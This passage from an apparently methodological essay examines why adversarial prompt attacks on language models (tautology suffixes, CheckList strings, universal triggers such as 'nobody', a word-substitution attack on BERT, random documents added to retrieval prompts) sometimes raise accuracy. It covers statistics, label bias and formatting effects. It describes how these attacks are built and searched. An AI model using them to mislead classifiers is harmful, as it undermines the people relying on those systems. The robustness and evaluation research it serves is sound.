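The standard way to compare two sets of answers to the same items is McNemar's test. It ignores every item on which the model was right both times or wrong both times, because those items say nothing about which prompt is better. That leaves the gained and lost answers. If the suffix had no tendency to help or harm, each of these would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

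p = 2 · P(X ≥ number gained), where X counts heads in (gained + lost) tosses

This form applies when gains outnumber losses. For the same net gain of nine, p depends on how many answers changed. With 13 gained and four lost, close to the rates assumed above, p is about 0.049, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. With 14 gained and five lost, p rises to 0.064, and with 19 gained and ten lost, it is about 0.14. Readers cannot distinguish between these cases from the published accuracies.

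The table also contains 35 comparisons, and anyone who looks for rises will pick out the largest. If no attack had any effect and the comparisons were independent, each would still have up to a 5% chance of crossing the threshold, and the chance of at least one crossing it could be as high as 83%. The Bonferroni correction, which is strict, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.0014 here. The SST-2 result fails this standard even in the most favourable case, nine answers gained and none lost, where the p-value is 0.004.

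All seven attacks on a task are compared with the same clean score, so the comparisons are not independent. If GPT-4's clean score on SST-2 were slightly too low, the CheckList and DeepWordBug gains would both look too large.

McNemar's test also treats the reviews as the only source of chance, so it tests whether the same suffix would help on other reviews of this kind. A claim about CheckList suffixes in general would also require a sample of suffixes, and the SST-2 figure probably reflects just one. If GPT-4's answers vary from run to run, that adds a third source of chance. Anyone who treats the nine extra correct reviews as a real effect should be as willing to accept that the suffix harmed accuracy on QNLI, where GPT-4 lost ten correct answers out of the same number of items.

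The choice of models matters in the same way as the choice of strings. PromptBench listed an average PDR of −0.00 (slightly below zero before rounding) for StressTest on QQP in an early release of its results, which covered four models. The standard deviation was 0.21. With Llama 2 and GPT-4 included, the average became 0.06. The first figure may be one of the gains on "some datasets" that Zhu and colleagues mention, but it depended on which models they had tested by then.

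### Why a complete search cannot raise accuracy

An attack is supposed to find the most harmful perturbation in an allowed set C. Write A(δ) for accuracy under the perturbation δ, so that A(0) is clean accuracy. If C includes the option of changing nothing, then

min over δ in C of A(δ) ≤ A(0)

because the minimum of a set of numbers cannot exceed any one of them. Worst-case accuracy is therefore never higher than clean accuracy.

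The same holds when the attacker may pick a different perturbation for each item, as in ordinary attacks on text. An item's worst-case score is 1 if the model answers correctly under every perturbation in C, and 0 otherwise. An item that the model gets wrong without any perturbation already scores 0, so no answers can be gained, g is zero, and the change in accuracy is −a·l. This attacker can do at least as much damage as one who must use a single perturbation for the whole dataset, because they can still choose the same one for every item.

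A rise under attack therefore means some condition of the argument did not hold. There may have been no search, as with the fixed tautologies of 2018 and CheckList's random handles. The allowed set may have excluded the unchanged input. The attacker may have searched with one model or dataset and reported results for another. The optimiser may have failed and returned something worse than its starting point, which also happens in attacks on image classifiers. Or the model may sample its words at random, so a prompt that scored badly during the search can score better when rerun.

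The search may also have selected perturbations for higher loss rather than lower accuracy. The formula that Zhu and colleagues give maximises loss, and a higher loss does not always mean lower accuracy. For example, a model choosing between two labels might give the correct label a probability of 0.6 on one item and 0.45 on another, so that it gets only the first right. A perturbation that moves both probabilities to 0.51 makes both answers right. Yet the total cross-entropy loss, the sum of −ln p over the two items, rises from 1.31 to 1.35, because the model has become less sure of the first answer. An attacker maximising this loss would therefore prefer this perturbation to leaving the inputs unchanged, even though it doubles accuracy.

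The example code in PromptBench's documentation does not have this problem, because it scores each candidate prompt by accuracy. But the StressTest attack seems to exclude the unchanged prompt, as Vicuna's gains on MNLI already suggested. In a run on ten film reviews logged in the documentation, Flan-T5-large got all ten right with the clean prompt and with each of the three suffixes. The attack returned the prompt with "and false is not true", the first suffix it had scored.

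The simplest explanation for that choice is that the code compares the suffixes only with each other and uses the clean score just to calculate the PDR. If the search had started with the clean prompt as its current choice, a rule that switches only when accuracy falls would have kept the clean prompt, and a rule that also switches on ties would have ended with the last suffix. An older PromptBench log, in which the clean prompt and the returned one both scored zero, also ends with the chosen suffix.

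A gain under these rules requires every candidate to raise accuracy, which is far more likely with StressTest's three tautologies than with CheckList's 50 random strings. If each string were equally likely to help or harm, independently of the others, all three tautologies would help on one prompt in eight, and all 50 random strings on about one in 10^15. Strings in the same position probably have similar effects, so the real difference is smaller, but it may still partly explain why the clearest gains for Vicuna came from the tautologies.

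Chance alone also makes the worst string in a larger set look more harmful. Suppose the effects of random strings on accuracy average zero, with a standard deviation of one point. The worst of three would then lower accuracy by about 0.8 points on average, and the worst of 50 by about 2.2.

A search that adapts to each item is a much stronger attack than a suffix chosen from a short list and shared by a thousand items, and it is far less likely to raise accuracy by accident. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked BERT on MNLI and on the older inference dataset from Bowman and colleagues. Their method removes each word in turn to measure how far BERT's confidence in the correct label falls. A trained network then proposes replacements for the most influential words, and the method keeps those that lower the confidence most. Within 20 queries per item, accuracy fell to about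 2%. In one case, replacing a full stop with the letter "g" changed BERT's answer from entailment, at 92% confidence, to neutral, at 58%.

### Transferred attacks

A transferred attack is optimised against one model and applied to another. The inequality gives no guarantee for such attacks, because the most harmful string for ChatGPT is not necessarily harmful to GPT-4. In the AdvGLUE experiment, the items changed along with the model, since the search used ChatGPT on ordinary GLUE items and the reported scores come from GPT-4 on AdvGLUE items. All five rises in the table could therefore have occurred even if the searches had worked perfectly on their original target.

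Averages across the whole benchmark fit this account. Zhu and colleagues attacked five models directly with seven attacks each, and none of the 35 average PDRs was negative. When they transferred adversarial prompts between Flan-T5-large, UL2, ChatGPT and Vicuna, 18 of the 84 averages were negative, counting one that rounds to −0.00. Vicuna was the target in 13 of the 18, and its low clean scores make its gains in PDR look larger. Of the 63 averages for the other three targets, five were negative, and four of those were no lower than −0.01.

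The CheckList strings show most clearly how much the search contributed. When Zhu and colleagues chose the string for the model being tested, the average PDR was 0.04 for Flan-T5-large, 0.04 for UL2 and 0.07 for ChatGPT. When they used a string chosen for another model, every average for these three targets was between −0.01 and 0.01. Apparently, a random string had almost no average effect on these models, and most of the modest harm in the direct attacks came from picking the worst string for each model.

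Some of it may also have come from how the prompts were chosen. The direct attacks used prompts that were among the model's own best, while the transferred attacks used prompts that were among another model's best.

### Starting from the best prompts

Zhu and colleagues attacked only the best three of every ten prompts, which biases the results towards losses. A prompt can reach the top three because its wording is good, but also because it happens to suit the particular test items. A perturbation disturbs that lucky match, so accuracy tends to fall back towards the average of all the prompts, an effect known as regression to the mean.

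Suppose a perturbation does no harm on average and leaves the spread of accuracies between prompts as it was. Let m be the mean accuracy of all the prompts and ρ the correlation between a prompt's accuracy before and after the perturbation. In the usual linear model, a prompt with clean accuracy a then has an expected perturbed accuracy of

m + ρ(a − m)

If the prompts average 70% and ρ = 0.5, a prompt at 76% should fall to 73% and one at 64% should rise to 67%. An experiment that attacks only the best prompts would miss the rise. Repeating the clean run on the same items would not reveal the problem, because the chance match between wording and items would remain.

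The bias grows as the prompts differ more in accuracy. The top three of ten draws from a normal distribution average 1.07 standard deviations above the mean. On SST-2, Flan-T5-large's clean accuracy averaged 94.8% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so its best three prompts should have scored about 95.3%. If a perturbation lowered their accuracy to the average, the PDR would be about 0.005. Vicuna averaged 21.1% with a standard deviation of 15.4 points, so its best three should have scored about 37.5%, and the same drop to the average would give a PDR of 0.44.

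Zhu and colleagues measured average PDRs on SST-2 of 0.04 for Flan-T5-large and 0.83 for Vicuna. Even complete regression to the mean would therefore explain only about half of Vicuna's loss and very little of Flan-T5-large's. Complete regression is an extreme assumption, since a prompt with a typo or a suffix still shares most of its wording with the original. The bias could still be large for Vicuna, and the published PDRs do not correct for it.

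Small datasets make the problem worse. The evaluation platform OpenCompass offers a version of PromptBench's attack that also ranks prompts by clean accuracy and attacks only the top few. In its documentation's example on WNLI, a two-label inference dataset, the four best prompts score 59.15%, 57.75%, 56.34% and 54.93%. WNLI's validation set has 71 items, so these scores are 42, 41, 40 and 39 correct answers, and each prompt beats the next by one item. The attack then reduces the best prompt's correct answers from 42 to 29, a drop of 18.31 points.

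A model that guessed could produce similar figures. Random guesses on 71 items would give 35.5 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2. The best of ten independent sets of guesses should score about 42. The example configuration lets the attack run through the dataset up to 100 times, and the worst of 100 sets should score about 25. Choosing a lucky prompt and then an unlucky variant could therefore produce a drop of 17 answers even if no perturbation did any harm. The true effect of selection would be smaller, because real prompts that differ by a word or two give similar answers. The example also does not establish that the model was guessing. But a fall from 42 to 29 is hard to interpret without knowing how much accuracy varies between harmless rewordings.

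Regression to the mean can also produce gains when the selected prompts are bad for the model being tested. This happened when Zhu and colleagues transferred prompts to Vicuna. Vicuna scored at most 5.3% with Flan-T5-large's three best task descriptions for CoLA, but averaged 35.3% on that dataset across prompts. Almost any change to such a prompt has more room to raise accuracy than to lower it.

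Vicuna's gains on MNLI must come from how the tautologies changed its answers. Selection does not explain the gains, because starting from Vicuna's own best prompts and keeping the most harmful tautology should both have lowered accuracy.

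## Perturbations that push answers towards one label

The tautologies that raised Vicuna's accuracy on MultiNLI may have made it choose one of the three labels more often. If a suffix makes a model answer "contradiction" more often, the model correctly labels some contradictions it had missed, but it also mislabels some entailments and neutral items. Accuracy rises if the model had been using that label too rarely, or if enough of the test items are contradictions.

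Tautologies are an obvious possible cause of this kind of shift, because Naik and colleagues wrote them to exploit dataset regularities. A dataset regularity is a surface feature, such as a negation word, that tends to appear with one label in a dataset without being the reason for that label.

### Guessing the label without the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for such regularities by training fastText, a simple classifier that mostly ignores word order, on the hypotheses alone. It should be impossible to tell whether a premise entails a sentence without seeing the premise, so the classifier should have done no better than always giving the most common label. That would score 34.3% on SNLI, the 2015 dataset from Bowman and colleagues, and 35.4% on MultiNLI. The classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9%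 on MultiNLI.

The clues came from the crowdworkers' habits. To write an entailed sentence quickly, they replaced "dog" with "animal". For a neutral one they added a purpose or a cause, and for a contradiction they often negated something. Gururangan and colleagues measured how closely a word goes with a label by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

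This measure is zero if the word appears with the label as often as chance would predict, and positive if it appears more often. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were all strongly associated with contradiction. So was "sleeping", since a sleeping person is not doing whatever the premise describes.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. On six of them, the network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label, with 69.0% accuracy on SNLI and 55.5% on MultiNLI. In their word counts for SNLI, all 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 84% of the 31 containing "no".

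The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. In SNLI, about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. The pattern is weaker in MultiNLI. A tautology adds four or five words to a hypothesis, so it could push a model towards "neutral" even if it contains no negation.

Models trained on these datasets seem to have picked up the regularities. Gururangan and colleagues split MultiNLI's test items into those that fastText got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 87.6% on the first group and 64.1% on the second. Some of this gap may exist because items whose label is easy to guess from the hypothesis can also involve easier inferences.

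Replacing the crowdworkers with language models has not removed the problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) describes inference datasets written by language models, in which hypothesis-only classifiers again do better than always guessing the most common label. The words that give away the label differ somewhat, and a capitalised "There", for example, points to entailment in the generated data but not in SNLI. Hypothesis-only classifiers are also still used to reduce such regularities, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

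### Which labels lost accuracy in the stress tests

Naik and colleagues found that adding "and false is not true" made all the systems wrongly answer "neutral" more often. It did not make them mistake more entailments and neutral items for contradictions, although that would be expected if models treat negation words as a sign of contradiction. Naik and colleagues suggest that the extra words reduced the overlap between the two sentences, and that this mattered more than the negation.

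They do not report accuracy for each label. But for the word-overlap test, which appends "and true is true" to the hypothesis, they give the share of each system's errors that were wrong "neutral" answers. I multiplied this share by the error rate to get wrong "neutral" answers as a percentage of all items. The table shows this percentage alongside the percentage for all other errors.

| System | Clean: wrong "neutral" | Clean: other errors | With suffix: wrong "neutral" | With suffix: other errors |
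|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked encoder | 8.6 | 17.2 | 22.8 | 30.0 |
| Gated-attention encoder | 8.7 | 17.6 | 35.3 | 6.4 |
| RiverCorners | 10.6 | 18.1 | 34.4 | 11.9 |
| InferSent | 10.3 | 19.4 | 43.2 | 6.9 |
| BiLSTM baseline | 11.5 | 18.3 | 35.8 | 7.2 |
| Bag-of-words baseline | 12.4 | 24.1 | 34.6 | 11.8 |

The other errors fell by between a third and two thirds in five of the six systems. They include every error on a neutral item, so accuracy on neutral items probably rose.

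With the suffix, InferSent's errors on neutral items came to at most 6.9% of the whole test set. About a third of the test items are neutral, so it must have got at least about 78% of them right, although its clean accuracy over all items was only 70.3%. Its clean accuracy on neutral items seems unlikely to have been that high, because most of its clean errors on the other items would then have had to confuse entailment with its opposite, contradiction. With the suffix, its accuracy on entailment and contradiction items was at best a little over a third.

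So the suffix "and true is true" very likely raised accuracy on one label, even though every system lost accuracy overall. On a test set of mostly neutral items, its effect would probably have looked like an improvement.

Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, repeated the tests on the transformer models BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. Their accuracy fell from 86–90% on clean data to 57–60% on the negation test. The length test, which puts its tautologies in the premise, lowered it by only 2.0 to 2.5 points. That fits the idea that the models relied on regularities in the hypothesis.

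However, the negation suffix pushed different models towards different labels. BERT and XLNet mainly mistook entailments for neutral items, while RoBERTa mainly made the opposite mistake. The suffix "and true is true" produced the same split. All three models had learned the task from the same kind of data, so the regularities in a dataset alone do not determine which label a suffix favours.

Aspillaga and colleagues give a figure of 93% for BERT mistaking entailments for neutral on the negation test, but they do not make clear what it is a percentage of. It cannot be a percentage of all errors, because these mistakes would then make up 40% of the test set, more than any one label does. If it means 93% of the entailments, BERT got at most 7% of them right. To reach its overall accuracy of 57.3%, it must then have got more than 80% of the other items right, close to its clean accuracy of 86.0%,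 so nearly all the drop in accuracy would have come from the entailments.

In one experiment, Aspillaga and colleagues removed the premise, and the transformers scored between 35.2% and 35.5%, no better than always giving the most common label. They conclude that these models relate the two sentences. But the result does not rule out reliance on regularities in the hypothesis, because the models, unlike the classifiers of 2018, had not been trained on items without a premise. A model that gave the same label whenever the premise was missing would get the same score, however much it relied on the hypothesis when the premise was present.

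Two later studies ran similar tests on larger models. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned (further trained) 19 models on each task. On the different parts of the stress tests, the best of the accurate models scored between 76.8% and 90.6%, which was 0.9 to 14.4 points below their accuracy on ordinary items.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight language models on a balanced selection of 3,000 MultiNLI items, with four kinds of prompt. They appended one of six tautologies containing a negation, such as "and green is not red", to each hypothesis. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Accuracy fell in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and prompt.

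The exception was Llama-2-13B-chat without solved examples, which rose from 54.3% to 54.6%, or by about nine items. The same model and prompt also had the only gain in a second test, where Yuan and colleagues inserted tautologies such as "and red is red" five times at various positions. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points, or about 33 items. These are the two largest gains in 64 comparisons, so chance could explain them.

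A model's tendency to favour one label could also explain the accuracy gains. Yuan and colleagues tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, whether or not it follows from the premise. When the hypothesis was a continuous stretch of the premise, Llama-2-13B-chat got 99.7% of the entailments right but only 6.0% of the other items. A model that favours "entailment" this strongly may benefit from a suffix that pushes it away from that label. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGLM3-6B, when given solved examples, answered "entailment" to every HANS item and still lost about three points under the negation suffix.

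### Universal triggers

The tautologies were fixed in advance, whereas Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for universal triggers, short strings that push a model towards a target label on any input from a dataset. The search starts with a filler word such as "the" and uses the gradient of the loss to estimate which replacement would most increase the probability of the target label, averaged over a batch of items. It then swaps in the best candidate and repeats.

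On SNLI, adding the single word "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis cut the accuracy of a model called Decomposable Attention on entailments from 89.46% to 0.15%. The model classified 99.43% of them as contradictions. Its accuracy on neutral items fell from 79.71% to 8.45%. A third model, which had not been used in the search for the word, was almost as vulnerable, with 0.50% accuracy on entailments.

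The trigger words closely follow the label statistics. Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI by their PMI with each label, and "nobody" came first for contradiction. "Nothing", "never", "sleeps" and "sleeping" were all above the 99th percentile. They also tried using high-PMI words as triggers without running the search. Prepending "no", "tv" or "naked" cut Decomposable Attention's accuracy on entailments to between 1.45% and 3.77%.

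"Tv" is the strongest evidence of these because it negates nothing. "Nobody" is weaker evidence because a person who reads it in front of a sentence might also doubt that the sentence still follows from the premise, so adding it may change the correct answer.

PMI does not explain every trigger. Of the ten that Wallace and colleagues list for entailment, "conspicuous" and "environments" rank only in the 22nd and 31st percentiles for PMI. Triggers also mostly failed to push models towards entailment. On contradictions, the best triggers lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average, mainly by changing answers to "neutral". Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed word cannot create such overlap, because each item has a different premise.

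"Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP" reports how adding "nobody" affects accuracy on entailment and neutral examples, but not on contradictions. The word pushes the model towards answering "contradiction", so it is unlikely to lower accuracy much on those examples. Decomposable Attention misses 15.2% of contradictions without the added word, so adding it could raise the model's accuracy on them by up to 15.2 points.

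Even in this best case, accuracy on a balanced test set would fall from 85% to about 36%, the average of 0.15%, 8.45% and 100%. "Nobody" would raise overall accuracy only if contradictions made up more than 84% of the items, assuming the rest were half entailments and half neutral. On a test set of contradictions alone, one of the most destructive triggers for this model could look like an improvement.

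### The mix of labels decides the sign

A weaker push can raise accuracy on an ordinary test set. Suppose a test set has 100 items for each of three labels. A negation suffix makes the model recognise ten contradictions it had missed, but also makes it mislabel three entailments and three neutral items as contradictions. The net gain is four correct answers out of 300, so overall accuracy rises by 1.3 points. Accuracy rises by ten points on the contradictions and falls by three on each of the other two labels.

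In general, let π be the share of a test set that carries a given label, and d the change in accuracy on the items with that label. Then

change in accuracy = π(E)·d(E) + π(N)·d(N) + π(C)·d(C)

where E, N and C stand for entailment, neutral and contradiction. In the example, d is +10 points for contradictions and −3 for the other two labels. The gains and losses cancel when contradictions make up 3/13 of the items, or 23%. With a smaller share of contradictions, the same suffix lowers the same model's accuracy.

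The HANS results include a real case, although the change to the prompt was not an attack. When Yuan and colleagues added three solved examples to the prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model answered "entailment" far more often on pairs such as "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" and "The actor encouraged the lawyer".

| Items | Without examples | With three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Entailments only | 69.5% | 93.3% |
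| Non-entailments only | 83.8% | 38.7% |
| Half entailments | 76.7% | 66.0% |
| 80% entailments | 72.4% | 82.4% |

The last two rows are weighted averages of the first two. The examples lowered accuracy by more than ten points on the balanced set that Yuan and colleagues used, but they would have raised it by ten on a set with 80% entailments. Accuracy would stay the same on a set with about 65% entailments.

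Pushing answers towards one label can raise accuracy even when the labels are balanced, as in the invented test set of 300 items. If a model underuses a label, a push towards it can help on any test set with enough items of that label. Balancing the labels only prevents gains that occur just because the favoured label is common.

### A suffix on the instruction

A tautology added to the hypothesis becomes part of the sentence the model judges. Its effect can vary from item to item because it changes how the hypothesis compares with its premise. The instruction suffixes used by Zhu and colleagues change neither the premise nor the hypothesis, so a pattern involving negation in hypotheses applies to them only if the model treats the "not" in the instruction as part of the item.

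An instruction suffix is the same for every item, so it cannot carry information about any of them. The highest accuracy that anyone could reach from the items alone stays the same. A gain must therefore come from how the model uses what it already has. One possibility is that the suffix changes the model's general preference for each label. In the simplest case, the model picks the label k with the highest value of

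log p(k | P, x) + b(k)

where p is the probability that the model gives the label under the clean instruction P for item x, and b is a shift caused by the suffix that depends on the label but not on the item.

In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) measured how much accuracy a model can gain from constants of this kind. They tested 12 open models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. For each model, dataset and prompt, they took 100 questions, balanced by correct answer, and averaged the log-probability of each possible answer. They then subtracted these averages from the log-probabilities on all the other questions.

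For Llama-3.1-8B with two solved examples in the prompt, the correction raised accuracy on a yes-or-no reading test from 59.0% to 87.9%. On MultiNLI, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 59.1%, and the instruction-tuned version's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.4%. On MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions, the correction changed the accuracy of both versions by less than a percentage point.

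On the inference task, accuracy had room to rise because most of the models overused "entailment", and Llama-3.1-8B almost never answered "contradiction". A model that never uses one of three equally common labels cannot score above 66.7%. A perturbation that pushes the model towards the missing label can correct many answers, because the model may already rate "contradiction" higher on items where it is correct than on other items, but not high enough to choose it.

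A badly chosen constant can lower accuracy, even though it contains no information about individual items. Bhatt and Ivanova also tried an older correction, which estimates a model's preferences from its response to an empty question such as "N/A". It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 11.8 points on arithmetic but lowered it by 14.0 points on social science questions, where it made the model's use of the four options much more uneven.

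The right constants also depend on the wording of the prompt. Bhatt and Ivanova took corrections calculated for one prompt format and applied them to another, with the same model and dataset. Only 65 of 624 transfers (10.42%) kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. On average, the transferred corrections left accuracy unchanged. The formats differed in whether they included an instruction and examples, which is a larger change than adding a five-word suffix. Still, if a suffix shifts these preferences at all, it would probably help some models on some datasets and harm others, as the tautologies did in PromptRobust.

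The wording of the labels can also bias a model towards one of them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models treat labels of different lengths inconsistently, even after the usual correction for length. Calibrating over whole labels improved F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, by up to 10%. Prompts for natural language inference often use labels of unequal length, such as "entailment" and "not_entailment".

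Bhatt and Ivanova found that larger and instruction-tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly across labels. These models have less imbalance for a shift towards one label to correct, so such shifts should raise their accuracy less often.

### How to test the explanation on PromptRobust

Separate confusion matrices for the clean and attacked instructions would show which labels the models chose. Each matrix would need a row for each correct label, a column for each answer, and an extra column for unreadable answers. The possible explanations imply different changes between the two matrices.

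| Explanation | Expected change under the suffix |
|---|---|
| Push towards one label | That label's column grows in every row |
| Better judgement of the items | Correct answers increase in every row, with no general growth of one column |
| More readable answers | The column of unreadable answers shrinks and the label columns grow |

The published accuracies for Vicuna rule out the possibility that a suffix simply moves answers from one label to another regardless of the item. Each such move would turn a wrong answer right with a probability equal to the new label's share of the items, and a right answer wrong with a probability equal to the old label's share. None of MultiNLI's three labels makes up more than 35.4% of the development data, so none can make up less than 29.2%. Even if every answer moved from the rarest label to the most common one, accuracy would rise by only about six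 points, which is too little to explain the published accuracies.

Two of Vicuna's gains, 6.7 and 7.1 points, were larger than that, although sampling could have made the labels in Zhu and colleagues' 1,000 items slightly less balanced. A push could explain these gains only if it mostly changed wrong answers, as Bhatt and Ivanova's correction does. Otherwise the suffix must have done something else, such as making more answers readable.

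Negation does not seem to be the cause either. Three of Vicuna's six gains came with "and true is true", which contains no negation.

Comparing suffixes of equal length, such as "and green is not red" and "and green is still green", would test this. If only the suffix with "not" increases the number of "contradiction" answers, the negation regularity is probably the cause. If both suffixes raise accuracy equally, the cause is more likely to be their length, position or effect on the answer format.

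The test strings should also avoid the words "true" and "false". In natural language inference, entailment means that the hypothesis is true and contradiction means that it is false, so the original tautologies contain near-synonyms of two of the labels. Five repetitions of "and true is true" add the word "true" to the instruction ten times. This could well push a model towards answering "entailment" for reasons unrelated to how crowdworkers wrote the dataset.

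A balanced test set with accuracy reported for each label would show whether a gain depends on the mix of labels. Applying Bhatt and Ivanova's correction separately to the clean and the attacked instruction would help show whether the gain comes from a general shift in preference. If the suffix only moved Vicuna towards a label it had underused, the two corrected accuracies should be about equal. If the attacked instruction still scored higher, a constant preference for one label could not explain the gain. The correction requires the model's label probabilities, which anyone can compute for an open model such as Vicuna.

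## Irrelevant text that changes the output format or the computation

Vicuna's gains on MultiNLI may have come from more readable answers rather than better judgement of the sentences. A suffix could also let a model do more computation before it answers. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly with irrelevant text much longer than a short tautology.

### Random documents in question-answering prompts

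The best-tested gain comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents related to a question and adds them to a language model's prompt. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) asked which documents help the model most. They took 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google, each paired with a "gold" document, the Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. They added up to 18 other passages of 100 words each to the gold document. Some were distracting documents, which the search system ranked highly but which lacked the answer. Others were random passages from a collection of 21 million.

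Each prompt began with an instruction to extract an answer of at most five tokens from the documents, or to respond "NO-RES" if none of them contained it. The documents came next, then the question. The four models had between 2.7 and 7 billion parameters. Cuconasu and colleagues compressed the models' weights to 4 bits to save memory, and limited responses to 15 tokens. A response counted as correct if it contained one of the accepted answers word for word.

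The table shows percentage accuracy when the added documents came before the gold document, which came directly before the question. Cells are blank where the input would have exceeded the model's limit.

| Documents added | Llama 2, distracting | Llama 2, random | MPT, random | Phi-2, random | Falcon, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 21.5 | 44.4 | 43.3 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 | 21.3 | 45.9 | 40.9 |
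| 2 | 39.7 | 50.3 | 26.6 | 46.1 | 39.1 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 | 29.3 | 43.1 | 39.5 |
| 8 | 37.5 | 56.1 | 29.1 | 42.6 | 37.0 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 | | | |

In one example, the model was asked who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo. Given only the gold document, it answered "Han Solo". It correctly answered "Lando Calrissian" when passages about a novelist and the history of Android came before the gold document.

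Adding random documents raised MPT's accuracy by up to 7.8 points. Llama 2 lost almost eight points with one random document and rose clearly above its starting accuracy only with 12 to 16, by about two points at most. Phi-2 gained less than two points before falling below its starting accuracy, and Falcon lost accuracy throughout. Their position also mattered. When the random documents came between the gold document and the question, Llama 2's accuracy fell to as low as 31%, although MPT still gained.

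The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, an improvement of up to 35%, but this is a relative gain from a second experiment, in which Llama 2 received whatever the search system returned, whether or not it contained the answer. The model's score rose by less than seven points, from 18.7% with four retrieved documents to 25.3% after Cuconasu and colleagues added 15 random ones. Adding the same number of Reddit posts instead raised the score to 27.9%, and adding passages of random words raised it to 26.3%. The added text therefore didn't have to resemble Wikipedia or make sense to improve the score.

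The scoring rule favoured guessing in that experiment. For about half of the questions, none of the four retrieved documents contained the answer. The model was then supposed to answer "NO-RES", which counted as wrong. Llama 2 could answer some questions without any documents (it scored 11% this way on the first set of questions), so any text that made it guess instead of abstaining could have raised its accuracy.

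Cuconasu and colleagues suggest an explanation based on attention. They mean the weights with which a transformer combines information from earlier tokens, not the gradient scores that Zhu and colleagues call attention. The entropy of these weights is

H = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

where aᵢ is the share of attention that goes to token i. Entropy is zero if all attention goes to a single token, and highest if every token gets the same share. Earlier research had linked extremely low entropy to degenerate output, so random documents might help by spreading attention more widely. When Cuconasu and colleagues added random documents to the gold document, entropy tripled. They still regard the cause of the gains as an open question.

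Any long addition to the prompt probably raises entropy, because attention has more tokens to spread over. Distracting documents lengthen the prompt as much as random ones do, and random documents add the same length when placed after the gold document, but both additions lowered Llama 2's accuracy. Unless entropy stayed low in those cases, higher entropy is not enough to improve the answers.

### Why the gain disappeared

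Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated these experiments and then changed the setup step by step. They got similar results in the original setup. Llama 2's score rose from 56.5% with the gold document alone to 58.7% with 14 random documents added, and MPT's rose from 18.1% to 26.8% with six. Part of MPT's rise may be due to an unusually low starting score, since it scored 21.7% with the gold document alone in their experiment on distracting documents.

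They first checked whether the 4-bit compression had caused the effect, and concluded that it had not, because the effect persisted at 16-bit precision. It did persist for MPT, whose accuracy rose from 17.5% to 28.1%. But in the same comparison, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 53.6% with 14 random documents. It was about 61% with and without them in a second set of 16-bit runs that used different software. So Llama 2's small gain appeared only in the compressed model.

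Mazuryk and colleagues then tested newer models and made three changes to the prompt and settings. They added a chat template, which wraps the prompt in the markers that chat models are trained to use to distinguish the user's text from their own. They raised the response limit from 15 to 100 tokens. They also removed the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" option from the instruction.

Each cell gives accuracy in per cent with the gold document alone, then with 14 random documents added. Each column keeps the changes from the previous column. Only the two Llama models have results for the intermediate steps.

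| Model | Original prompt | + chat template | + 100-token limit | + revised instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 9.1 → 22.9 | 54.7 → 68.9 | 81.3 → 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 → 67.9 | 67.5 → 35.2 | 77.7 → 80.8 | 87.0 → 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 → 72.4 | | | 85.7 → 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3 → 68.6 | | | 85.7 → 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 → 52.3 | | | 87.1 → 86.8 |

Llama 3's 53-point gain with the original prompt was by far the largest in the study, mostly because of formatting. With the gold document alone, 73.6% of its responses contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)", and 98.5% of those responses were wrong. Llama 3 seems to have continued the prompt as though it were a blank form. Using the chat template largely solved this problem and raised accuracy to 67.5% without any random documents.

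With the template and the same 15-token limit, the effect reversed, and adding 14 random documents roughly halved Llama 3's accuracy. Responses now often began with a phrase such as "The answer can be found in Document" and hit the limit before reaching the answer. These cut-off responses made up 46.0% of Llama 3's errors with the gold document alone and 73.6% with 14 random documents. As a share of all responses, they rose from 15% to 48%, which almost exactly matches the 32-point fall in accuracy.

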